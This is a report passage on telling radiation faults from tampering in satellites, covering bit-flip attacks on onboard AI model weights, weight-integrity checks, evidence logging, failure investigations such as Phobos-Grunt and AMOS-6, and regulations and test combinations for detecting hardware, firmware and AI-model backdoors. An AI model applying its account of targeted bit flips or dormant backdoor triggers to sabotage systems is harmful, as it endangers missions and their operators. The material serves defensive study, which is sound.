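Like radiation, malicious software can change bits in memory. It can write to memory directly or use Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of a memory chip. Li and colleagues point out that deliberate faults, for example from a laser, exploit weaknesses similar to those that radiation exposes.

Deliberately chosen bit flips can do far more damage than random ones. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), an early demonstration, searched an image classifier for the bits that would increase its errors most if flipped. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

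Whether disastrous damage from a few flips points to tampering depends heavily on how the model stores its numbers. The classifier used 8-bit whole numbers, in which a flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps, whereas one flip in a 32-bit floating-point number can make a weight extremely large. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) found that 500 random flips hardly affected a small 8-bit integer model. In one of three trials on the 32-bit version, ten or fewer random flips reduced accuracy by 72.7 percentage points.

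Even 8-bit models may be more fragile in orbit than they appear in tests that flip random bits. Wang, Qiu and colleagues built an emulator that reproduces the patterns of radiation errors in a satellite computer's memory. A hundred random flips that ignored the memory's layout reduced a scene classifier's accuracy by about 1%. A hundred realistic single-bit upsets reduced it by 31% to 56%, and a mixture that included clusters by 48% to 96%. The emulator covered everything the model loads into memory, including the plan of the calculation, which may explain part of the difference.

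The positions of the flipped bits are therefore better evidence than the damage. If each flip in an 8-bit model were equally likely to hit any of a weight's eight bits, the chance that 13 flips would all hit the most significant bit would be one in 550 billion. Before relying on such a number, investigators should check how the weights map onto the physical chip, because one particle could hit the same bit of several neighbouring weights.

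Investigators also need to look soon, because random flips accumulate. An 8-bit version of ResNet-50, a common image model, takes up about 24.3 mebibytes, so at Jason-2's rate radiation would flip about 97 of its bits a day. After a day without checks, the 13 chosen flips would be among 110. About 25 of these would be in the most significant bit, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Radiation alone would produce an excess that large about 0.2% of the time. That is still suspicious, but it is much weaker evidence than the 13 flips alone, which would all land in the most significant bit by chance only one time in 550 billion.

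### Checking the weights

Designers can add checks specifically for AI weights. *RADAR* (2021) calculates a 2-bit signature for each group of weights and compares it with a stored one while the model runs. It caught more than 95% of targeted bit flips on average and added less than 2% to the running time. Newer methods differ in which changes they detect and how much overhead they add.

| Check | What it finds | Reported cost |
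| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of all weights, in *BridgeHammer* (2026) | Any change, but not its position | 2.42 ms for a 262-kibibyte model, 206 ms for a 24.3-mebibyte one |
| *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) | Any single flipped bit in a protected weight | 0.41% more chip area, 0.63% more dynamic power, no added memory |
| *TERMon* | Flips that change the model's behaviour | About 7% of a small FPGA's logic, an estimated 151 milliwatts |

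A single hash takes little compute, but a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering if the memory has no error correction. At 97 bit flips a day, the hash would stop matching about 15 minutes after each reload. *Crossfire* (2025) hashes each layer of the model separately, then uses finer checks to find the damage within a layer. After a repair, it hashes the layer again to confirm that the repair worked.

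SANAI can also repair weights. It hides error-correcting data in the least important bits of the model, using a secret key so that an attacker can't easily concentrate more errors in one place than the code can correct. After an attack with 500 chosen bit flips reduced a small image classifier's accuracy to 10.1%, the repair restored it to 94.9%. But Rahaman and colleagues assume that errors occur only in the protected layers, not in the layers that carry the hidden data. Radiation will cause errors in both, so the method still needs to be tested under that condition.

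TERMon instead monitors the model for unusual values while it processes images. In the 32-bit model, it flagged 66.5% to 100% of images when the bit flips were harmful, and about 1% when they were harmless or absent. This helps the operator avoid reloading a model that still works, but an investigator would also want to know about harmless flips because they may come from a failed attack.

### Keeping the evidence

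A memory controller that corrects flipped bits without recording them destroys the evidence of which bits changed, when, and how often the same address was hit. A malicious component could then make hundreds of failed attempts to alter a model while the satellite appeared to the operator to be working normally.

In Google's test, the memory reported corrected single-bit errors only when they exceeded a threshold that the manufacturer had set and the researchers couldn't change, so they couldn't calculate the ratio of corrected to uncorrectable errors. SOHO's recorder does better because it counts every correction, although its counter sometimes overflowed in violent solar storms.

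Reloading software can erase evidence too. Each detector on the FUSE ultraviolet telescope had an upset about once every three days. Sahnow et al. describe in *On-Orbit Performance of the Far Ultraviolet Spectroscopic Explorer (FUSE) Satellite* how the flight computer reloaded the damaged code whenever it detected an upset. Reloading is a sensible way to keep a telescope running, but the computer should first save the damaged section, or at least the bits that differ from the approved copy.

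A useful record of a bit flip includes the time, the address, and the old and new values. The operator can work out the satellite's position from the time. At 16 bytes per record, 97 flips a day would take up less than 2 kilobytes, so even a very small satellite has room for the records. They should be stored where a malicious component can't edit them.

### Comparing the possible causes

GRACE Follow-On, a pair of satellites that measure the Earth's gravity, shows how convincing the evidence for radiation can be. *Disturbances from Single Event Upsets in the GRACE Follow-On Laser Ranging Interferometer* (Misfeldt, Bekal and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for upsets in the instrument that measures the distance between the satellites. Each satellite records the same laser signal in four channels. A mechanical disturbance affects all four and leaves a lasting step in the data, while a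 flipped bit affects only one, and its effect disappears within seconds. The researchers simulated bit flips in the instrument's software filters and compared the resulting shapes with the measurements.

Two satellites had 29 upsets between June 2018 and the end of 2022, 14 on one and 15 on the other. Almost half occurred in the South Atlantic Anomaly. A defect in one unit is unlikely to produce such an even split, and few causes other than radiation would follow the Earth's magnetic field.

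The table gives the patterns an investigator might expect from each cause.

| Evidence | Radiation | Defect | Tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Many events in the South Atlantic Anomaly | No link with it, unless something else changes there | No link with it, or events over a chosen target |
| Solar storms | More events in exposed orbits | No change | No change, unless the attacker uses storms as cover |
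| Reloading a clean copy | Fixes a flipped bit; the next one is elsewhere | A bug returns under the same conditions | Returns with the trigger if the malicious part is still there |
| Sister satellites | Similar rates, different times | Often the same fault under the same conditions | The same fault if the whole batch was altered; otherwise only one satellite |
| Ground spare | Works normally unless irradiated | Often reproduces the fault | Reproduces it only if the spare was altered too and the tester supplies the trigger |

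Suppose a satellite spends 10% of its time in the South Atlantic Anomaly and has ten upsets, all of them elsewhere. If half of radiation-induced upsets normally occur in the Anomaly, the chance that radiation would produce this pattern is about 0.1%, compared with about 35% for a cause unrelated to location. The pattern is strong evidence against radiation, but a software bug explains it as well as a Trojan does.

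Quiet space weather is only weak evidence against radiation as the cause of an upset, because most radiation upsets happen when there is no storm. Curdt and Fleck attribute 6% of SOHO's upsets between 1996 and 2008 to particles from the Sun and the rest to cosmic rays from elsewhere in the galaxy.

To distinguish tampering from a defect, investigators usually have to find the alteration, such as firmware that differs from the approved build or a circuit that isn't in the design. A ground spare is useful because they can take it apart. It should come from the same production lot and run the same software as the satellite, and the owner should keep it under seal. Wang, Qiu and colleagues, for example, had access to a payload computer identical to the one on the Chaohu-1 radar satellite. Even if a spare works normally, someone may have altered only the unit that flew.

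### Phobos-Grunt

Russia launched Phobos-Grunt in November 2011 to collect soil from a moon of Mars. The probe never fired its engine to leave Earth orbit and fell back to Earth on 15 January 2012. Before the investigation ended, the head of the Russian space agency, Vladimir Popovkin, hinted at foreign sabotage, the news site IOL reported. Russian officials quoted in the press had also blamed an American radar, a solar storm and counterfeit chips, according to the Planetary Society's *Phobos-Grunt Failure Report Released*.

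The official commission on the failure of Russia's Phobos-Grunt probe considered radiation the most likely cause and ruled out "external or foreign influence", according to Silicon Republic's *Space radiation now blamed for Russia's Phobos-Grunt failure* (2012). AmericaSpace's *Cheap Non-Space Parts Doomed Phobos Mission* (2012) quotes the commission's explanation that heavy charged particles corrupted the computer's memory during the second orbit. A watchdog timer then restarted the computer. The commission's head said 62% of the probe's microchips were of a lower "industrial" class, according to The Moscow Times (2012).

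Outside experts doubted this explanation. It required particles to disable two chips at almost the same moment, which Scientific American's *Controversy Surrounds Russia's Claim that Cosmic Rays Caused Mars Mission Failure* describes as statistically very unlikely. For illustration, if each chip independently had a one in 1,000 chance of being disabled per orbit, the chance of losing both in the same orbit would be one in a million, whereas a single software fault could restart the whole system. Louis Friedman, a former director of The Planetary Society, also objected in Space.com's *Russia: Computer Crash Doomed Russian Mars Probe* that the probe was below the radiation belts. This argument is weaker, since the GRACE Follow-On satellites usually fly below the belts too and still have upsets.

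One of the commission's own groups blamed a design error and too little ground testing of the control system, according to a leaked finding reported in International Business Times' *Radiation Blamed for Russia's Phobos-Grunt Probe Failure*. Investigators couldn't examine the computer's memory after the crash, so it remains unclear whether radiation or software was the cause. Sabotage is the weakest of the three explanations, because it has no positive evidence and the probe had plenty of ordinary weaknesses. Distinguishing radiation from software still matters because, as Oberg warns in *Open issues with the official Phobos-Grunt accident report*, remedies based on the official cause may not work if that cause is wrong.

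### AMOS-6

On 1 September 2016, a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket exploded while crews were fuelling it at Cape Canaveral, destroying the AMOS-6 communications satellite. SpaceX considered sabotage, including a shot fired at the rocket from a nearby roof.

The investigators had far more evidence than those on Phobos-Grunt. SatNews (2017) reports that they studied more than 3,000 channels of video and telemetry covering the 93 milliseconds between the first unusual reading and the loss of the second stage. They also had the debris, because the rocket was still on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US Air Force and NASA took part, according to CompositesWorld's *SpaceX announces COPV's role in September rocket explosion*.

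Investigators traced the explosion to one of three helium tanks inside the second stage's liquid oxygen tank. Each helium tank had an aluminium liner wrapped in carbon fibre, and the liners of recovered tanks had buckled. Oxygen could collect in the buckles and become trapped when the tank was pressurised, and friction could then ignite it. According to The Planetary Society's *SpaceX is ready to fly rockets again*, the cold helium may also have frozen some of the oxygen.

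The buckles alone don't rule out sabotage, because if tanks of this type often buckled, investigators would have found buckles even if someone had shot the rocket. The case for an accident is strong because the telemetry, the debris and a known physical mechanism all pointed to the same tank, and SpaceX ran tests in California and Texas to check the explanation. The exact sequence is less certain. The team identified "several credible causes", all involving oxygen trapped in buckles, and International Business Times' *SpaceX reveals cause of Falcon 9 rocket explosion* reports that the corrective actions addressed all of them. SpaceX could therefore make the rocket safer without knowing which one had occurred.

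### The hole in Soyuz MS-09

In August 2018, the crew of the International Space Station traced a small air leak to a hole in Soyuz MS-09, a Russian spacecraft docked there. Cosmonauts sealed it with epoxy. Spaceflight Now's *Russians investigate cause of Soyuz leak, focus on human error* reports that Russian engineers ruled out a meteoroid or debris strike and concluded that someone had drilled the hole. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, said that an "unsteady hand" had made several attempts and scraped the surrounding metal, according to The Moscow Times (2018).

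These marks show how the hole was made, but not who made it, when or why. A technician might have drilled in the wrong place and hidden the mistake, or someone might have damaged the spacecraft on purpose. Rogozin initially left open whether the hole was made on Earth or in space. In October 2018, SpaceNews reported that he had said it was not a manufacturing defect. NASA responded that this would make the hole an isolated problem, but did not endorse any theory of sabotage.

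Outsiders can't re-examine the hole because that part of the spacecraft burned up during reentry. Roscosmos kept samples, but Rogozin said in 2019 that the agency knew what had happened and would not tell anyone, according to *Roscosmos finds causes of hole in Soyuz MS-09, but won't disclose them* (2019). In 2021, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported that investigators had sent their results to law enforcement, as Snopes recounts. Russian media also accused an American astronaut of drilling the hole, but Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, said the accusation was false.

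The public evidence isn't enough to accuse anyone or to establish an accident. The samples are of little use to outsiders while Roscosmos keeps its findings secret.

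## What the rules require and how the tests combine

Few laws require a satellite builder to look for tampering. The clearest exceptions are the rules for satellites that support US national security. Most other builders have only advice to follow, so they decide for themselves which tests are worth the money.

### What is mandatory and what is advice

The main American policy is Space Policy Directive 5, the White House's *Cybersecurity Principles for Space Systems*, which President Trump signed in September 2020. It covers launch vehicles as well as satellites. Its passage on suppliers recommends only that owners and operators consider tracking manufactured products, buying from trusted suppliers and "identifying counterfeit, fraudulent, and malicious equipment", and it names no test. The directive also allows the burden to vary with a spacecraft's size, mission length and ability to manoeuvre.

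A licence can make some of this advice mandatory. NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, also licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth, and NOAA (2022) explains how operators can meet its cybersecurity requirements. The guidance applies the directive's principles and lists supply-chain controls, from which operators choose those that suit their risks.

NIST has written voluntary guides for commercial satellite operators and for ground stations. They build on its Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security goals. One goal in the framework's 2024 version is to assess the authenticity and integrity of hardware and software before buying and using them, but the framework does not specify how.

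NIST also publishes a much more detailed catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, which covers counterfeit components, tamper detection and firmware integrity. Federal agencies must apply it to their information systems, but it has been unclear whether those include spacecraft. An expert quoted by Inside Cybersecurity called this question a "big policy discussion" under President Biden.

NASA's protection standard concentrates on securing the command link. NASA also has a best-practice guide, one of the few that ENISA could find for commercial operators, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Probes Space Threat Landscape in New Report*. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the guide was optional for NASA's own spacecraft programmes.

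The rules for national-security missions are stricter. The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Information Assurance Policy for Space Systems* (2012) set minimum standards for them, and the committee finished its latest update in August 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Cybersecurity Rules for Pentagon’s Commercial Satellite Vendors* reports that satellites must now have onboard real-time intrusion detection, a hardware root of trust (a protected starting point for secure boot) and a process for patching software. Commercial operators that sell services for these missions must comply.

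Brandon Bailey of The Aerospace Corporation doubts that such requirements are enforced. At a conference, he asked vendors whether anyone was holding them accountable, and answered "Probably not". His doubts have a precedent in a 2018 review, in which the Pentagon's inspector general examined supplier checks for four critical systems, according to SatNews' *DoD Inspector General Has “Concerns” for Air Force Space Command’s Supply Chain* (2018). The Air Force had not followed an existing Pentagon rule that critical components come from trusted suppliers, as SOFREP's *New report America’s missile defense and GPS satellites have been left vulnerable* recounts.

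The newest standard is IEEE 3536-2026, which the engineering association IEEE (2026) published in July. It sets out a process for designing individual components. According to IEEE's *P3536*, a team documents the mission failures it most wants to avoid, works out how an attacker could cause them, and writes technical requirements to prevent them. A team could therefore end up with a requirement to compare its star trackers, but only if it thought of false orientations as a possible failure. The standard is voluntary, and CYSAT reported in November that a companion standard on specific controls was still unpublished.

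The European Union may go further. The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would require operators to manage security risks, including those from their suppliers. The law firm Hogan Lovells found that the Commission, the Parliament's lead negotiator and the Council, which represents national governments, differed on cybersecurity requirements and on how to treat operators from outside the EU. In spring 2026 every member state was still withholding its final agreement, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act* reports that the EU's space commissioner hoped for a deal in the second half of the year. But by early December governments had rejected a third rewrite, according to SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026).

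The proposal is not yet binding. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, already requires many operators of ground infrastructure to address the security of their direct suppliers, but it doesn't prescribe tests for chips or reaction wheels.

None of these rules appears to require a test for a backdoor in an AI model. Space Policy Directive 5 doesn't mention AI models, and neither does IEEE's description of its standard. The Aerospace Corporation's advisory requirements recommend using machine learning to detect attacks, which is different from testing a model for a backdoor. A general rule on software integrity may cover the model file, but a builder could comply by signing a model that already has a backdoor.

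### What the Pentagon knows about its suppliers

The summary of GAO's *Space Supply Chains*, published on 17 November 2026, deals with shortages, manufacturing capacity and unclear leadership rather than tampering. GAO reviewed three Space Force programmes as the Pentagon moves from a few large satellites to networks of hundreds of smaller ones, and all three reported supply problems. One missile-warning programme postponed its first launch from September 2026 to May 2027 and blamed shortages of circuit boards and long waits for microelectronics, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Calls for Coordinated Management of U.S. Military Space Supply Risks* (2026).

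GAO planned to review five programmes but left out two whose managers hadn't looked closely at their supply chains, according to DefenseScoop's *Space industrial base stretched thin amid low-orbit satellite constellation shift, GAO says* (2026). This finding is the most relevant to tampering because a manager who doesn't know who makes a part can't check whether that company has altered it.

Shortages can also weaken defences against tampering by pushing buyers towards independent brokers and making it harder to buy the same device from several vendors. Two of the three programmes named radiation-hardened processors as a supply risk, and a second source would be especially useful for those parts. The Pentagon accepted all three of GAO's recommendations, which concern leadership, coordination and formal guidance. The recommendations might help the Pentagon map its suppliers, but they don't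 add any tests.

### How tests combine

Suppose a builder has three tests, each of which misses half of all alterations. If the tests fail independently, the chance that an alteration gets past all three is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

But if half of all alterations have a dormant trigger that none of the three tests sets off, the tests together still miss 50% of alterations, and the second and third tests add nothing.

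Real tests will usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of alterations have a trigger that none of the three tests can set off, and that each test independently misses one in six of the others. Each test again misses 50% overall, but together they miss

0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)³ = 40.3%

A fourth test of the same kind would reduce this only to about 40.0%. A different test that catches half of the dormant triggers, and nothing else, would reduce it to 20.3%. So the builder should choose a next test that catches what the earlier ones miss, even if its overall detection rate is lower.

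Many common checks share weaknesses. A factory test, a week of burn-in and a basic integration test can all pass a component that stays dormant until it reaches orbit, like some of those in *SpyChain*. Signatures, secure boot and attestation all accept code that the vendor altered. Running several AI backdoor detectors may not help much if they all look for a strong trigger.

False alarms add up as well. If three independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of clean parts, at least one of them will flag a given clean part about 14% of the time. In a satellite with 20 clean parts, that is about three false alarms. The builder could avoid nearly all of them by rejecting a part only when all three tests flag it, but would then catch only 12.5% of the alterations in the first example. It makes more sense to follow any alarm with a slower, more reliable test.

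Nobody seems to have measured how much these tests overlap on a whole satellite. The blind trial suggested for integration tests could do this if it covered every kind of test and reported which alterations each one found. Most studies report separate detection rates, which aren't enough to measure overlap.

### A university CubeSat and a government satellite

The right combination of tests depends on who can reach a part, what damage it could do if tampered with, and how much each test costs. Of two hypothetical missions, one is a $300,000 CubeSat that students built to photograph coastlines. It has no thrusters and uses a downloaded model to delete cloudy images. The other is a $500 million government satellite that tracks ships for a navy and uses an onboard model to choose which images analysts see first. The numbers in the table show the order of priority.

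| Part | University CubeSat | Government satellite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 4. Authorised distributors; a sealed spare | 1. Imaging of sample chips against the layout; power fingerprints for the rest |
| Firmware | 1. Hash comparison; secure boot switched on; debug ports closed | 2. Source code review; reproducible builds; two signatures; attestation |
| Peripherals | 2. A long simulated mission with all components running; recordings of bus and radio traffic | 3. Devices from three vendors; a blind trial with planted triggers; onboard intrusion detection |
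| AI model | 3. A quick scan of the weights; comparison with the accelerator; thumbnails of deleted images | 4. A trusted starting model; trigger reconstruction; known-answer tests in orbit |

The students should start with firmware because many people can reach it before launch and the checks take only hours. Malicious firmware in the radio or flight computer could also end the whole mission. Peripherals come next, since the team can't read most vendors' code but can watch what the devices do. The AI model comes third because a malicious one would lose the team only some pictures, and thumbnails would probably reveal the problem. Chips come last because imaging would destroy parts the team needs, and an attacker able to alter a processor's design is unlikely to have chosen a student project as the target. If the CubeSat had thrusters, a hijacker might be able to steer it towards other satellites,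 so protecting the thruster commands would become the top priority.

The government satellite is a far more attractive target than the students' satellite, and its owner can't replace a chip after launch. Chip tests also have to come early, before technicians solder the parts to boards. Unlike the students, the government has enough buying power to demand layouts and extra samples. It can replace firmware in orbit, but altered firmware could prevent the replacement, so firmware ranks second, after chips. Peripherals rank below firmware because the satellite can carry spares from other vendors and ignore one whose output doesn't match the others.

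The AI model ranks last for the government only because the operator can replace it and analysts can still look at the images it ranked low. If the satellite deleted those images, as the CubeSat does, the model should rank second, because an attacker could then hide a ship without leaving anything for analysts to find.

The earlier arithmetic shows why each mission needs more than one kind of firmware check. Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of all firmware alterations happen at the vendor and half happen after the firmware leaves it. Comparing hashes with the vendor's list catches all of the later alterations and none of the vendor's own. If the students add attestation against the same list, they will still miss 50% of all alterations. If they instead add a simulated mission that exposes 40% of the vendor's alterations, they will miss 30%. The government could add a source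 code review to the hash comparison and simulated mission. If the review independently catches half of the remaining alterations, the government will miss 15%.

### Who should pay for the tests

The case against compulsory full testing is that small missions couldn't afford it. The advisory requirements in The Aerospace Corporation's *Exploitation of software vulnerabilities (bugs)* suggest what a full list might include: a manual review of all flight code, independent testing of all software, and a ban on compiled programs supplied without source code and with little or no warranty. One person reading 1,000 lines a day would need 200 working days to review 200,000 lines. The ban could also rule out many cheap peripherals.

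A rough calculation shows how little a small mission can justify spending. Suppose that there is a 0.1% chance that someone has altered the CubeSat's radio in a way that would destroy the mission, and that a $20,000 laboratory test would catch half of such alterations in time to replace the radio. The test saves an average of

0.001 × 0.5 × $300,000 = $150

With a 1% chance of tampering, the same test would save the government satellite's owner $2.5 million on average. A law requiring both owners to buy the test would make sense for the government satellite but waste the other owner's money. The figures are invented and leave out harm to other people, but more careful estimates would probably still show a large gap between the two.

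More controls aren't always better, even for national-security spacecraft. The Aerospace Corporation judged 250 controls in the government's general list unnecessary for spacecraft and warned against "maximalist checklists".

Supporters of shared testing argue, reasonably, that owners who use the same part can split the cost of testing it. Suppose the CubeSat's radio also flies on 19 commercial satellites worth $5 million each, with the same 0.1% risk. The test is worth $2,500 to each of their owners, or $47,500 in total, which is more than twice its price. They could pay for it together and let the university use the result for free. The university would only have to compare hashes to confirm that its radio has the same firmware. This works less well for chips, because there is no equally simple way to confirm that two of them are identical.

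The US Department of Homeland Security is trying a version of this with SpaceCOP, a prototype intrusion detector for satellites. It is working with The Aerospace Corporation and plans to release the results as open source. Ernest Wong, who leads the department's technical work on space systems, said the main goal was to "lower the cost of security". An engineer at a company that sells security tools predicted that the result would be overpriced, "a $500 hammer", but Proof Labs has already licensed the technology to build on it. ExecutiveGov reports that the department has also helped publish a list of warning signs and a method for deciding which protections to install first. These may be more useful to a university than another detector.

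Requiring suppliers to disclose more is another way to avoid repeating the same work. GAO reported in 2025 that the Pentagon had not tested using contracts to make suppliers reveal where their goods come from. Some officials said the information was readily available, while others feared that collecting it would cost too much or that suppliers would refuse. A trial on a few contracts would settle this cheaply. A part's country of origin doesn't show whether anyone altered it, though, and a dishonest supplier can lie, as the aluminium manufacturer's employees did for years. Suppliers could give more useful evidence by letting an independent laboratory examine their source code and publish the hash of the version it tested. They could do this without showing the code to competitors.

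Shared testing also has a weakness, because every customer relies on the same result. If the laboratory misses a trigger, or an attacker bribes an employee there, all 20 missions could fly the same malicious radio. The government satellite's owner should therefore have a different team repeat the most important tests. The university would still be better off with the shared result than with no test.
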